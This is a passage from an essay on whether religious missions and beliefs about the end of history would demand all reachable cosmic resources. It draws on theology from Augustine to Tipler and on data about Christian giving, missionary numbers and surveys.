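| One large galaxy | 10²¹ | 10¹⁵ | one millionth |
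| Every star within reach | 10³² | 10²⁶ | one millionth |

The heralds' ratio assumes that each preacher can reach a great many people. Mott reported estimates from experts in the mission fields that ranged from one missionary per 10,000 people to one per 100,000, with one per 20,000 the most common. He also wanted ten local workers for every missionary. That makes 11 workers per 20,000 people, about 550 times the heralds' ratio, and would still leave more than 99.9 percent of people free for other activities.

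The heralds' share is tiny, but in the last row a millionth of everything is still 10¹⁶ stars, or about 100,000 large galaxies. Unlike the valley people's satiation point, the heralds' depends mainly on how many beings other people create. These heralds have no reason to go to a galaxy that everyone else leaves empty, but if settlers fill it, they will want 10¹⁵ preachers there.

Heralds of this kind should care a great deal about who is on each ship and very little about who owns the stars. Sending preachers with the settlers takes the fewest resources, at one seat per million passengers. If a ship leaves without a preacher, the heralds have to send another ship after it, and the first may have gone too far to ever be caught.

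Making sure that nobody is missed takes surprisingly little extra effort per person, at least when the goal is only for everyone to hear the message. Suppose each attempt to tell someone fails one time in ten, independently of earlier attempts. After *n* attempts, the chance that a given person still hasn't heard is 10⁻ⁿ. To be about 90 percent sure of missing nobody, a mission would need 11 attempts per person among 10 billion people and 33 per person among 10³², so a population 10²² times larger requires only three times as many attempts per person. In practice the failures would not be independent, since someone who avoids one preacher will probably avoid the next.

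Repeated attempts cannot guarantee acceptance, though. If one person in a trillion would refuse whatever the heralds did, a world of 10 billion would probably have no such person, but a population of 10³² would have about 10²⁰ of them. Under the all-or-nothing score, every birth elsewhere could then make the whole mission fail. Heralds who count misses would also have a reason to want their neighbors to have fewer children.

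Heralds who want as many believers as possible need the most resources. Once everyone alive has accepted the message, they can add believers only by adding people, and each person needs food, energy and somewhere to live. Their ideal is linear, and they want all the resources within reach, a million times as much as heralds who want only to keep one preacher for every million people.

### If a soul is worth infinitely much

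Some believers would object to putting any price on a soul. In Mark's Gospel, Jesus asks what good it is to gain the whole world and lose one's soul, and Mott wrote of "the infinite need of men without Christ." An argument against trading resources might go like this:

1. A single soul's eternal fate matters infinitely more than any finite good.
2. Any galaxy the heralds give up might have helped them to save a soul.
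3. Other people can offer only finite goods in return.
4. The heralds should therefore refuse every exchange.

The third premise is false. Other people can offer access to listeners, for example by giving a preacher a seat on each of their ships. Heralds who believe the first premise should happily give up an empty galaxy for one more good chance to save a soul. If saving souls has infinite value, they would be eager to trade away everything else for it, and they should refuse only exchanges that leave souls worse off overall.

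Giving each soul infinite value does not help the heralds choose, either. A one percent chance of saving a soul and a 90 percent chance would both have infinite expected value, yet the heralds would surely prefer the second. One solution is to rank options by the expected number of souls saved, and use finite goods only to break ties. The value of extra resources then depends again on how much they improve the chance of saving people. If that chance stops improving after one preacher per million, the mission is satiated at that point, however much each soul is worth.

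In *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*, the philosopher Eric Sampson uses infinite stakes to pose a dilemma for secular longtermists, who give great weight to the far future and often try to prevent human extinction. He asks them to consider a "religious catastrophe," in which trillions of people or more go to hell forever for rejecting the true God or religion. He argues that extinction would be finitely bad, because only finitely many people could have lived before the universe ran down, whereas eternal suffering would be infinitely bad, or at least grow worse without limit.

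Sampson then argues that the probability is not negligible. He lists common estimates of existential risk over the next century, including 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with ours. At least 57 percent of people belong to religions that teach heaven and hell. In a 2020 survey, about 19 percent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned toward theism. If a third of that group believes in hell, so does about 6 percent of a skeptical profession. He concludes that longtermists must either support work against religious catastrophe, such as funding missionaries, or stop working on risks whose reduction has no greater expected value, which would include most of their usual causes.

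The argument's weakest step is inferring how likely hell is from how many people believe in it. In the comments on AgentMa's 2025 post of Sampson's summary, Cody Fenwick pointed out that the 6 percent need not be skeptical just because philosophers in general are. He also doubted that Jesus's words about eternal punishment describe endless suffering, and thought hell much less likely than an asteroid impact. Another reader complained that Sampson had cited only the beliefs of "apes," which are evidence about ape psychology. Sampson replies that nobody is justified in being certain, or nearly certain, that hell does not exist. But a person can assign hell a very low probability without being certain, and the summary offers little evidence for hell itself that would raise that probability.

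A different problem, raised by Ozzie Gooen, is that if infinite stakes matter so much, somebody can always invent a religion with higher ones, in which each sinner's fault condemns infinitely many people. Sampson thinks we may ignore vanishingly small probabilities, but that the probability of religious catastrophe is not that small. This would exclude Gooen's invented religion, but somebody has to choose the cutoff. Skeptics could also dismiss hell if they showed that its probability falls below the same cutoff.

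Fenwick's last objection, that converting someone to the wrong religion might send that person to hell, bears most directly on missions. Sampson compares choosing a religion to choosing between lottery tickets with the same infinite prize, where we should take the ticket more likely to win. He concludes that longtermists should fund religions in proportion to their probabilities. That does not follow from the lottery comparison, which would favor giving all the funding to the most probable religion.

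The right split depends on the returns to resources. Suppose one religion has a 30 percent chance of being true and another has a 10 percent chance. If doubling the resources always saves twice as many souls, all of them should go to the first religion. If the returns are logarithmic, the best split maximizes 0.3 log(*r*₁) + 0.1 log(*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two religions' shares. This gives three quarters to the first religion and one quarter to the second, in proportion to their probabilities. Sampson's advice makes sense for missions that become less effective as they grow. It also assumes that resources given to one religion do not undo the work of the other, which Fenwick doubts.

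### Beings who are not human

"Every being" may include more than people. Muslims have believed in a mission to nonhuman beings since the beginning of Islam. In the Quran, a group of jinn, whom God made from fire, overhear a recitation, believe it, and go home to warn their own people, with no further need for a human missionary.

C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer and novelist, considered beings from other planets in "Religion and Rocketry," an essay of 1958. He thought they would pose a serious problem for the Christian belief that God became man "for us men and for our salvation" only if we knew the answers to five questions:

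1. Are there animals anywhere except on Earth?
2. Do any of them have rational souls, able to recognize good as more than their own advantage?
3. Are any of those fallen, as humans are?
4. If so, has God denied them redemption through Christ, who might also have lived and died on their world?
5. If he has, is this the only way in which God could redeem them?

These questions can also limit a mission. Creatures without rational souls could not receive the message, and creatures who had never fallen would not need it. According to Christianity Today (2023), Lewis told Anglican leaders in 1945 that if God had specially sought Earth, this might mean "only that it has strayed." If so, missionaries could visit a million inhabited worlds and find that humans were the only ones who needed their message.

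Lewis did allow that humans might have a much larger task. Paul writes in Romans 8 that the whole creation is waiting for deliverance. Lewis thought Paul probably had only Earth in mind, but he considered it possible that redemption was meant to begin with humans and spread through them to other species. Unless humans had such a role, he expected contact to be a calamity. The first travelers would probably be greedy or ruthless, and later missionaries might condemn harmless customs as sins or try to teach those "from whom they had better learn." He asked his readers to resist "theological imperialism" and wondered whether the distances between worlds were God's quarantine.

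Theologians have long disagreed about whether one Incarnation is enough for the whole universe. In the 15th century, the Franciscan William of Vorilong argued that Christ's death on Earth could redeem the inhabitants of other worlds, even infinitely many, and that it would not be fitting for him to die again elsewhere. In the 1950s, the Anglican E. L. Mascall defended the possibility of further incarnations. If Vorilong was right, beings on other worlds might learn of their redemption only from Earth, which would give missionaries a reason to travel. Missionaries would not have that reason if each fallen species had its own incarnation.

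The Vatican astronomers Guy Consolmagno and Paul Mueller used a question about baptizing extraterrestrials as the title of their 2014 book. According to RealClearReligion's *How C.S. Lewis Used Aliens to Show Our Failings* (2016), Pope Francis said later that year that he would baptize an extraterrestrial who asked. A church that waits for visitors to ask would need far fewer resources than one that sends a ship to every inhabited planet.

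Some Christians would extend the mission to artificial minds. Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor in Florida, said in 2015 that he did not think Christ's redemption was limited to humans, and that people should encourage autonomous AI to take part in it. Most theologians would first want to know whether such a machine could sin or have a soul. If Benek is right, the number of beings to reach could grow quickly, because a computer can copy an artificial mind much faster than parents can raise a child.

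Copying minds might even help heralds who only want everyone to hear their message, because a mind that had heard and understood it could be copied a billion times, and every copy would remember it. But an opponent could just as easily copy a mind that had refused the message, and heralds who need everyone to accept it would then have a billion more refusals to overcome.

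## Beliefs about the end of history and what they ask for

Heralds who dread a refusal being copied a billion times may hope that history ends before anyone can make the copies. An eschatology is a tradition's teaching about the end or final state of the world, and it often covers everything that exists, as when God judges every person or renews heaven and earth. A believer who expects God to remake all 10²² reachable stars on a day of God's choosing has no need to own any of them beforehand, so such a belief need not lead people to want every star.

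How much believers would gain from owning stars depends on who brings the end about (God alone, or people helping), when it comes, and whether the final state has a fixed size. Let *u*(*r*) be how good believers expect the final state to be if they hold *r* stars, and let *q* be the chance that history lasts long enough for them to use those stars. Then

gain from *r* stars = *q* × (*u*(*r*) − *u*(0)).

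If God alone brings about the end, *u*(*r*) equals *u*(0), and the gain is zero however good the final state is. If the end is very near, *q* is close to zero. If the final state has a fixed size, *u* stops rising once the community has enough stars to complete it. Believers will want everything only if they think that people help bring about the end, that there is time to do so, and that the final state has no limit or needs the whole universe.

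The formula covers only the end itself, not what the same believers need for their own practice until then.

### When the end is near

In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 106 April 2022 Final Topline* (2022), 39 percent of 10,156 American adults said we are living in the end times, and 58 percent said we are not. According to Pew's analysis, the share who said yes was 76 percent among people in historically Black Protestant churches, 63 percent among evangelicals and 27 percent among Catholics. Even among people with no religion it was 23 percent, though some of them were perhaps thinking of climate change or nuclear war.

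Other researchers have worded their questions differently. *Why is JD Vance Talking about the End Times?*, by the political scientists Neiheisel and Djupe (2026), reports how many people agreed with a statement about prophecy. For *End of world beliefs are common*, the psychologists Billet, White and colleagues (2026) asked people about the world ending in their lifetime.

| Source | Question or statement | Share of respondents |
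|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2022 | "Do you believe we are living in the end times?" | 39% yes |
| Pew Research Center, 2022 | Jesus will return to Earth someday | 55% yes |
| Pew Research Center, 2022 | Jesus will return in my lifetime | 10% definitely or probably |
| Neiheisel and Djupe, 2021 | "We are currently entering into the prophesied End Times" | 33% agree |
| Neiheisel and Djupe, 2023 | The same statement | 29% agree |
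| Billet and colleagues, 2026 | The world will end within my lifetime | About a third yes |

In Pew's survey, four times as many people say that we are living in the end times as expect to see Jesus return. Some Christians hold that the last days began with the apostles, so a person can believe we are living in the end times and still expect another thousand years of history. Few respondents seem to have a precise timetable in mind. Theologians distinguish premillennialists, who expect the world to get worse until Jesus returns, from postmillennialists, who expect it to improve first. Twenty percent of adults in the survey took something like the first view and 3 percent the second, while 32 percent said that nobody can know what will happen before Jesus returns. Neiheisel and Djupe think that since the late 1970s the public has merged these views into a general sense that the end is coming.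 They cite US Vice President JD Vance, who said in an interview that the end might be thousands of years away or a few months.

The merger matters for resources because postmillennialists have something to build. If people must first bring the world to a high point of peace and faith, a community might want a good deal of land and money to do it. A premillennialist who expects the world to get worse has no such project.

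Few people who expect the world to end soon seem to act on that belief. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, recalls an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one person in seven worldwide thought the end was near, and 8 percent expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Yet hardly anyone took out a large loan expecting never to repay it.

Some people sincerely believe that the world is about to end. The American radio preacher Harold Camping taught that God would take the saved to heaven on May 21, 2011, and destroy everything else five months later. In the weeks before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, offered his followers a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum four weeks later, which would be after May 21. Nearly all of them preferred the $5 to any later sum up to $500. Leaving aside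 ordinary impatience, someone who turns down $500 for $5 must think there is less than a one percent chance of being able to spend it. These followers would have seen no value in a galaxy that nobody could reach for millions of years.

Augenblick and colleagues made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Jesus to return soon but believe that nobody can know the day. The Adventists chose much as people do in ordinary laboratory studies of patience. Their church, which grew out of a movement that expected Judgment Day in 1843, had 16.3 million members by 2012. A community can evidently expect an imminent end for well over a century while it builds schools and hospitals whose benefits will take decades to arrive.

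People who expect the world to end on a fixed date have no use for distant galaxies, but the deadline can make them want a great deal of money before then. Camping's network spent tens of millions of dollars on its warning, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

Whether believers have reason to ask for distant resources depends on how sure they are that history will end before they can reach them. Suppose the heralds think history has a one in a thousand chance of ending each year. A ship traveling at almost the speed of light would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. The chance that it would arrive before the end is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so these heralds have no reason to ask for Andromeda. Now suppose they are 99 percent sure that the end will come this century, and think that otherwise it will not come for billions of years. Andromeda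 then keeps one percent of its value, and heralds with a linear ideal would still prefer it to the few stars they could reach in time.

Ordinary believers in the end times have not stopped caring about later generations either. In Pew's survey, 87 percent of adults said that being willing to make sacrifices for future generations described them at least somewhat. Since 39 percent thought we are living in the end times, at least 26 percent of adults, or two thirds of the end-times group, must have said both. Telling a pollster this requires no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what people would do. In 2013 the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce concluded that belief in the Second Coming makes Americans less willing to act on climate change. Carter (2013), a Christian writer, called their conclusion absurd. He had a point about the survey question, because most people who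 believe that Jesus will return do not say it will happen soon.

Billet and colleagues separated beliefs that earlier studies had lumped together. They surveyed 1,409 American adults and asked each about one type of global risk, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who felt the end was close saw the risk as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against it, such as martial law. People who thought a divine power would cause the end were less willing to support them. The study cannot show that the beliefs caused the attitudes. But it fits the formula better than the usual picture of the passive doomsayer, because people who felt the end was close supported doing more, and the belief linked to supporting less was about who acts.

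### A fixed number of the saved

Augustine, the North African bishop who died in 430, thought that after some of the angels rebelled and all of humanity sinned, God decided to restore part of humanity to fill the fallen angels' places. The heavenly city would then have as many citizens as before, he explained in *The Enchiridion*, and "perhaps" more. He wrote that nobody on Earth knows the number of saints or of devils, but that God does and has told the loyal angels how many humans will join them.

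The citizens of the heavenly city Augustine describes in *City of God* would use no cosmic resources. They are immortal, so the city needs no new generations to replace the dead, and its population never grows. They need no fuel because God is "their common food and nourishment."

Nearly seven centuries later, Anselm argued in *Cur Deus Homo* that God must have known the best number of rational beings to enjoy him forever, and that it would be unfitting for the final number to be smaller or larger. Since some angels fell, he reasoned, God has to make up the number, and can do so only from human beings. Anselm ruled out new angels partly because a proper replacement would have to stay loyal without ever having seen a rebel punished, which was no longer possible.

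Augustine had said that saved humans might outnumber the fallen angels. Anselm argued that they would, but he did not consider the extra humans a surplus. He thought God had probably never created enough angels to fill heaven and had always meant humans to take the remaining places. One of his reasons was that if the numbers were equal, each saved human would know they owed their place to an angel's fall, and might be glad of it. If more humans were saved, none of them could be sure. Anselm offered this only as an opinion, to be held until God revealed something clearer.

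Augustine thought the heavenly city could rejoice in extra citizens, while Anselm thought its value peaks at one exact number. For Anselm, one more citizen would spoil the city, much as a fiftieth family would make an Amish district too big to meet in a barn. He also thought history would continue until that number was reached. People will go on having children until the number of the elect is complete, he held, and then births will cease and God will renew the material world.

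Someone could use that rule to argue for settling other galaxies. Suppose that the number of people to be saved is a trillion and that God saves one person in ten. At today's rate of about 135 million births a year, reaching that number would take another 73,000 years. With a hundred times as many births, on other planets, it would take about 730. Settlers could then bring the end sooner, though they could not make it any better. Neither theologian proposed this, and both would have answered that God sets the date.

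Both accounts are weak guides to resources because the number is secret. In the 13th century, Thomas Aquinas listed several theories about it and concluded that it was better to say that God alone knows. A fixed number could still be larger than Earth could ever supply, though in that case God would presumably also provide the planets needed to reach it.

### Raising everyone who has ever died

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, thought that Christians should not simply wait for the resurrection. He wanted humanity to unite in what he called the common task of bringing every dead person back to life by scientific means. Medzibrodszky explains that Fedorov used two Russian words that differ by one letter, *voskresenie* for a resurrection that happens to people and *voskreshenie* for one that people carry out. Fedorov argued that a dead parent, unlike a fellow citizen or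 comrade, cannot be replaced, so anyone who truly loves their parents must want them back in the flesh.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*, Fedorov believed that if people failed to unite, God would raise the dead without their help, but would save only the elect and punish the rest forever. In his view, then, saving everyone depends on human effort. In the formula, *u*(0) is partial salvation, and *u*(*r*) rises to complete salvation if people have what they need for the work.

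The resurrected would also need somewhere to live. The Space Review reports that Fedorov did not think Earth could hold everyone at once, and expected people to find room on other planets. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that roughly 117 billion people had been born by 2022. Housing them all would take about 15 Earths with 8 billion people each, about the world's population in 2022. At 10 billion people per star, as in the earlier tables, they would need 12 stars, and there are about that many within nine light years of the Sun.

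PRB, a demographic research group, assumed that humanity began with two people in 190,000 BC, and says its method probably underestimates the total. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives about 93 billion by one method and more than 140 billion by another, both starting in 50,000 BC. Those totals would mean between 12 and 18 Earths. The total would be higher still if Fedorov's ancestors included earlier human species. PRB also estimates that life expectancy at birth was only about ten years for most of human history, so a great many of the resurrected would be small children who needed care.

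Fifteen Earths is about one part in 10²¹ of cosmic resources, but at 135 million births a year, the project would need another Earth every 59 years. If mortals first filled every reachable star system, there would be no room to resurrect even one past generation. Fedorov seems to have seen this difficulty, since he wanted people eventually to put the energy they now spend on having children into resurrecting their parents. Births would then stop, and the number of planets needed would stop growing.

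Besides homes for the resurrected, Fedorov imagined expeditions across the cosmos to recover the particles that had once made up our ancestors. The search could stay within 200,000 light years of Earth, less than a tenth of the way to Andromeda, because nothing that left a human body in the past 200,000 years can have traveled farther. The search may not be necessary, since any carbon atom would do as well as the original. Research into resurrection might take far more resources than either the search or the planets, but nobody can estimate how much, because nobody knows how to begin.

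A more serious objection to the figure of 15 Earths is that Fedorov may have wanted more than housing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the colonization, or "spiritualization," of the universe among his aims, and Google Arts & Culture describes his reunited families as spreading divine life around it. The common task has a satiation point of a dozen stars if settling other planets is only a way to make room. But if the whole universe has to come alive, the task is unfinished until people have reached every star they can. The 117 billion resurrected people would be far too few to fill 10²² stars, and Fedorov's followers would want as much as the most demanding heralds.

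Many readers have dismissed the project as a fantasy, and the harshest critics were Christians. The theologian Georges Florovsky complained that it left little room for grace. If he was right that only God can raise the dead, then more resources would not help, so *u*(*r*) again equals *u*(0) and the planets would stay empty.

### Increase without end

The scripture of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, often called the Mormon church, contains what looks like a linear ideal. In section 132 of the *Doctrine and Covenants*, a revelation Joseph Smith recorded in 1843, couples who marry under God's everlasting covenant and remain faithful receive "a continuation of the seeds forever and ever." Section 131 says that those without such a marriage cannot have an increase. Church leaders explained in 1916 that exalted couples will become parents of spirit children, who will go through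 the same stages of life as their parents did. If some of those children reach exaltation and have children in turn, the family will keep growing forever.

In 1853 the apostle Orson Pratt concluded that when a god's inheritance becomes too small for his family, he and his sons organize a new world and send the spirits there. Church leaders later condemned parts of Pratt's writings, and it would be unfair to treat this passage as official doctrine. In its 2014 essay *Becoming Like God*, the church objects to the cartoonish picture of believers receiving their own planets. It says that members imagine exaltation less as things they will get than as their present relationships, purified and raised.

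Scholars disagree about what Smith meant by "increase." Brian Hales argues Smith taught that exalted parents have spirit children. Samuel Brown puts more weight on adoption, which joined Smith's followers in a single heavenly family. Smith also taught that intelligence is uncreated. If exalted parents adopt or organize spirits that have always existed, their families can grow without adding anyone to the universe.

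Even on the most literal reading, the believers' demand for resources is small. An eternal family can grow without limit, and Smith taught that spirit is a finer kind of matter, so the growth would presumably need material. But it begins only after the resurrection, among people who share in everything God has, and in Latter-day Saint scripture God has already made worlds without number. Buying a galaxy now would not make anyone's eternal family larger. A couple who want such a family need a temple where they can marry, so their ideal is satiable in the resources that people on Earth could divide.

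A smaller group, the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, instead holds that science and technology are among the means God has ordained for exaltation, including the creation of worlds. If people have to make those worlds themselves from matter within their reach, a couple with a galaxy can make more of them than a couple with a star. Members who read the promise this way and value each added child equally would have a linear ideal.

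### A universe that has to be used up

The physicist Frank Tipler proposed the most demanding eschatology in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He assumed that the universe would stop expanding and collapse. Before then, intelligent life, mostly in the form of machines, would spread through all of it and steer the collapse so that space shrank faster in some directions than in others. The resulting temperature differences would supply ever more energy, so computers could run ever faster and complete infinitely many steps before the last moment, which Tipler called the Omega Point and identified with God. People living inside the computers would experience a life without end. They would include everyone who had ever died, since the machines would be able to simulate every person who could have lived.

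On this theory, steering the collapse requires control of the whole universe, so controlling any smaller share is worth nothing. A follower of Tipler would refuse to leave even one galaxy to people who might not cooperate, but would have unlimited computing time to offer them in return. The valley people could have a simulated valley that lasted forever, if they were willing to live in one.

Literally endless life for everyone would take the whole cosmos, but resurrection alone would take far less. Tipler used a physical limit on information to argue that a human body contains at most about 10⁴⁵ bits. For the 117 billion people who have ever lived, that comes to around 10⁵⁶ bits. A machine that stored one bit per atom would need fewer atoms than the Sun contains.

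The Omega Point requires the universe to collapse, but in 1998 astronomers found that its expansion is speeding up. Tipler answered that future life could cancel the acceleration by destroying ordinary matter on a vast scale, but he persuaded few physicists. The cosmologist George Ellis had already called Tipler's book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" in *Nature*. If the universe will not collapse, or if life can never reach all of it, then people who still believed in the Omega Point would want all cosmic resources, but no share of them would bring it closer.

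### Are eschatological ideals insatiable?

The argument that believers in an eschatology can never have enough resources has two premises. The first is that an eschatology concerns the whole world, and the second is that fulfilling an ideal that concerns the whole world takes all the world's resources. The second premise does not hold in most of the cases.

| Belief | Who acts | When | Size of the final state | Cosmic resources needed |
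|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camping's dated end | God | Within weeks | The saved only | None |
| Augustine's heavenly city | God | Unknown | Known to God, perhaps above the original number | None |
| Anselm's perfect number | God | When the number is complete | One exact number | None |
| Fedorov, housing the dead | People, or God if they fail | When science allows | Everyone who has died | About 15 Earths |
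| Fedorov, a living universe | People | When science allows | The whole universe | Everything |
| Eternal increase, as the church explains it | God, with exalted couples | After the resurrection | No limit | None |
| Eternal increase by technology | People, by means God ordained | When science allows | No limit | Everything |
| Tipler's Omega Point | Living beings and machines | At the final collapse | Endless life for all | Everything |

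The premise holds for the Omega Point, for the technological reading of eternal increase, and for Fedorov if he wanted a living universe. In all three, people have to do the work themselves. Augustine, Anselm and mainstream Latter-day Saint teaching are counterexamples. The Latter-day Saint teaching is the strongest of these, because the eternal increase it describes has no limit and still gives believers no reason to acquire a galaxy.

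The insatiable cases also have far fewer adherents. The Latter-day Saints count more than 17 million members, while the Mormon Transhumanist Association has perhaps a few thousand. That could change if technology made raising the dead or building worlds look feasible. Believers who now leave such things to God would then have to decide whether he intends them to do the work themselves.

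## What believers give to mission and to their own practice today

Believers who leave the end of the world to God must still decide how to use this year's income. Their decisions are some evidence of whether communal ideals or universal missions are stronger at present, as are the hours they give, the places their missionaries go, and their answers to pollsters. The poll answers are the weakest evidence because giving them requires no sacrifice.

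Spending can also be a poor measure of believers' priorities. A congregation's budget may pay for preaching to the neighbors as well as for its own worship, and a mission may get little money because it needs little, as with the heralds who want only one preacher for every million people.

### Money

The fullest accounts cover Christians. A team of demographers has published a table of world Christianity every year since 1985. *Status of Global Christianity, 2025, in the Context of 1900–2050* (Zurlo and Johnson 2025) estimates that Christians earn $74 trillion a year and give $1.383 trillion of it, about 1.9 percent, to Christian causes. The team no longer estimates how much goes to foreign missions (Zurlo, Johnson and Crossing 2024, *World Christianity 2025*), so the figures for missions below come from *Status of Global Christianity, 2023, in the Context of 1900–2050* (Johnson and Zurlo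 2023).

| Year | Christians' income | Giving to Christian causes | Giving as share of income | Foreign missions | Missions as share of giving | Missions as share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | $270 billion | $8 billion | 3.0% | $200 million | 2.5% | 0.07% |
| 1970 | $4.1 trillion | $70 billion | 1.7% | $3 billion | 4.3% | 0.07% |
| 2000 | $18 trillion | $320 billion | 1.8% | $18 billion | 5.6% | 0.10% |
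| 2023 | $56 trillion | $945 billion | 1.7% | $55 billion | 5.8% | 0.10% |
| 2025 | $74 trillion | $1.383 trillion | 1.9% | no estimate | | |

Of every $1,000 that Christians earned in 2023, they gave about $17 to Christian causes, and $1 of that went to foreign missions. Of the $896 billion given in 2022, Mission Frontiers assigns 82 percent to the pastoral work of local churches, 12 percent to missions within the same, mostly Christian, countries, and 5.7 percent to non-Christians elsewhere. The Lausanne Movement's *Financial Giving* says that only "a sliver" of Christian wealth goes to Christian causes, and that most Western Christian wealth stays within the Western church.

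Nobody could collect the accounts of 4.4 million congregations, so these numbers are estimates based on other estimates. To estimate income, the demographers assume that Christians in each country earn the national average. The World Christian Database (2015) called this a "simple assumption," and the World Christian Database (2026) still treats a Christian's wealth as equal to anyone else's in the same country. The assumption is clearly wrong in Pakistan, where many urban Christians can get only badly paid sanitation work. The average used is gross national income per person, which includes company profits and taxes that households can't spend. In 2015 the demographers took it from a United Nations report that adjusts incomes for local prices, so the figures don't measure how many dollars people could send abroad. All this probably makes Christians look richer, and therefore less generous,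 than they are.

The income estimates also vary widely. In 2023 Johnson and Zurlo projected that Christians would earn $57 trillion in 2025, but the estimate made in 2025 was $74 trillion. The 2025 edition projects $178 trillion for 2050, while Zurlo, in *Global Christianity 2026*, suggests $80 trillion for 2075. In October 2026 the World Christian Database (2026) lowered its count of Christians in 2025 from 2.6 billion to 2.5 billion, mainly because of new census data on migrants and a reassessment of China. If income fell in proportion, the $74 trillion estimate would drop to about $71 trillion.

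The shares of giving have changed much less than the totals. Missions received 5.6 percent in 2000 and 5.8 percent in 2023, and Eternal Perspective Ministries' *Approximate Global Missions Statistics, 2002 AD* (2002) lists 5.7 percent. The breakdown in Mission Frontiers for 2022 is almost identical to one that researchers made for 2000, so somebody has probably applied old percentages to a new total. The table's estimate for "ecclesiastical crime," which means embezzlement by church officials, may have been made the same way. Johnson and Zurlo put it at $62 billion in 2023, more than the income of all foreign missions. The estimate for 2025 was $92 billion, but Evangelical Focus' *The Global South concentrates the growth of Christianity, new study confirms* (2026) reports about $70 billion in the 2026 edition. The drop more likely reflects a new method than a decline in embezzlement.

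Stewardship's *Generosity Report 2026* (2026) provides a rough check on the world estimate. Christians in the United Kingdom report giving £116 a month, or 4.7 percent of their income after tax. Of this, £91 goes to Christian causes, or about 3.7 percent of income, which is twice the world estimate. People may exaggerate their generosity, and income after tax is a smaller base than national income. But even if the world figure were twice as high and missions received the same share of it, Christians would spend only about $2 of every $1,000 of income on foreign missions.

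### Missionaries and other people's time

Evangelical Focus reports 455,000 foreign missionaries in 2026. Using the lower count of Christians, that is one missionary for about every 5,500 believers. The number of missionaries grew from 62,000 in 1900 to 420,000 in 2000, faster than the number of Christians. Since 2000, the number of missionaries has grown by about 8 percent, while the number of Christians has grown by at least a quarter. Another 13.6 million people work for churches in their own countries, 30 for every missionary abroad.

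These averages conceal some very different strands. The Latter-day Saints had about 74,000 full-time teaching missionaries at the end of 2024, or one for roughly every 240 members. Jehovah's Witnesses, who preach from door to door, reported about 2.09 billion hours of preaching and teaching in 2019, when they had some 8.5 million active members. That is nearly five hours a week each. At 2,000 hours a year, it equals the work of more than a million full-time missionaries, from about one in 300 of the world's Christians. (In 2023 their leaders stopped asking most members to count hours, so the calculation cannot be brought up to date.)

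Believers can also give time to a mission within their own faith. The Tablighi Jamaat, a movement founded in India in the 1920s, asks Muslim men to travel and preach for three days a month and forty days a year. They mostly visit other Muslims and urge them to pray regularly and return to the mosque. The travel and preaching resemble a universal mission, but much of the work serves a communal ideal on a very large scale.

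### Where missionaries go

The Lausanne Movement found in 2024 that about 97 percent of some 450,000 Christian missionaries go to people who already have access to the gospel (Christianity Today, *Lausanne Report*, 2024). The United States sends the most missionaries, 135,000, and also receives the most, 38,000. More missionaries go to Europe than to Asia, where 60 percent of the world's people live.

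The other 97 percent of missionaries do not necessarily work among Christians, since a secular Parisian with a church on the corner also has access to the gospel. Eternal Perspective Ministries' list shows 74 percent of Protestant missionaries among nominal Christians in 2002, with 6 percent among Muslims, 2 percent among Hindus and the rest spread over other groups. On the same list, only 2 to 3 percent of all missionaries worked among "unreached" peoples, those without a local church able to evangelize them. The current figure is about the same, either because the share has barely changed in more than twenty years or because people are repeating an old estimate. It may soon change, because the World Christian Database is preparing a report on a new method of estimating access to the gospel.

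Estimates of how many people lack access to the gospel also differ. Zurlo and Johnson count 2.2 billion, or 27 percent of the world. Christianity Today cites the Joshua Project's figure of 3.34 billion, or about 42 percent. The Joshua Project sorts humanity into people groups, so its figure may include people who have heard the gospel but belong to a group with hardly any Christians.

The commonest estimate in Mott's survey of experts, one missionary per 20,000 people, makes it possible to judge whether there are simply too few missionaries. Using Zurlo and Johnson's figures for 2025:

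| | People per missionary |
|---|---|
| Mott's commonest estimate of what the work needs | 20,000 |
| All 450,000 missionaries, spread evenly over the whole world | 18,200 |
| The 3 percent who go to people without access | 164,000 |

There are already enough missionaries to meet Mott's standard for the entire planet, including places with many churches. Meeting it for the 2.2 billion people without access would take about 111,000 missionaries, a quarter of the present force, but only about 13,500 go to them. The ten local workers Mott wanted alongside each missionary would be harder to find in places with almost no Christians.

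The gap has several possible explanations. Nearly three fifths of the unreached peoples live in India and Pakistan, where Hindu nationalism and blasphemy laws make missionary work difficult or dangerous. Churches also tend to send people where they already have friends and share a language. And missionaries who want people to accept Christianity, not only hear about it, have a good reason to go to Paris, where nearly everyone has heard of Jesus and many have stopped believing in him. The 97 percent figure is therefore strong evidence that missionaries do not give priority to people who have never heard of Jesus, but weaker evidence that they care mainly about their own community.

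### What believers tell pollsters

Someone who thinks many religions lead to heaven has less reason to convert others than someone who thinks only one does. In 2007, Pew Research Center asked Americans of many faiths to choose between the statements "My religion is the one, true faith leading to eternal life" and "Many religions can lead to eternal life."

| Group in the United States, 2007 | One true faith | Many religions |
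|---|---|---|
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 80% | 16% |
| Latter-day Saints | 57% | 39% |
| Evangelical Protestants | 36% | 57% |
| Muslims | 33% | 56% |
| Catholics | 16% | 79% |
| Mainline Protestants | 12% | 83% |
| Jews | 5% | 82% |
| Hindus | 5% | 89% |
| Everyone with a religion | 24% | 70% |

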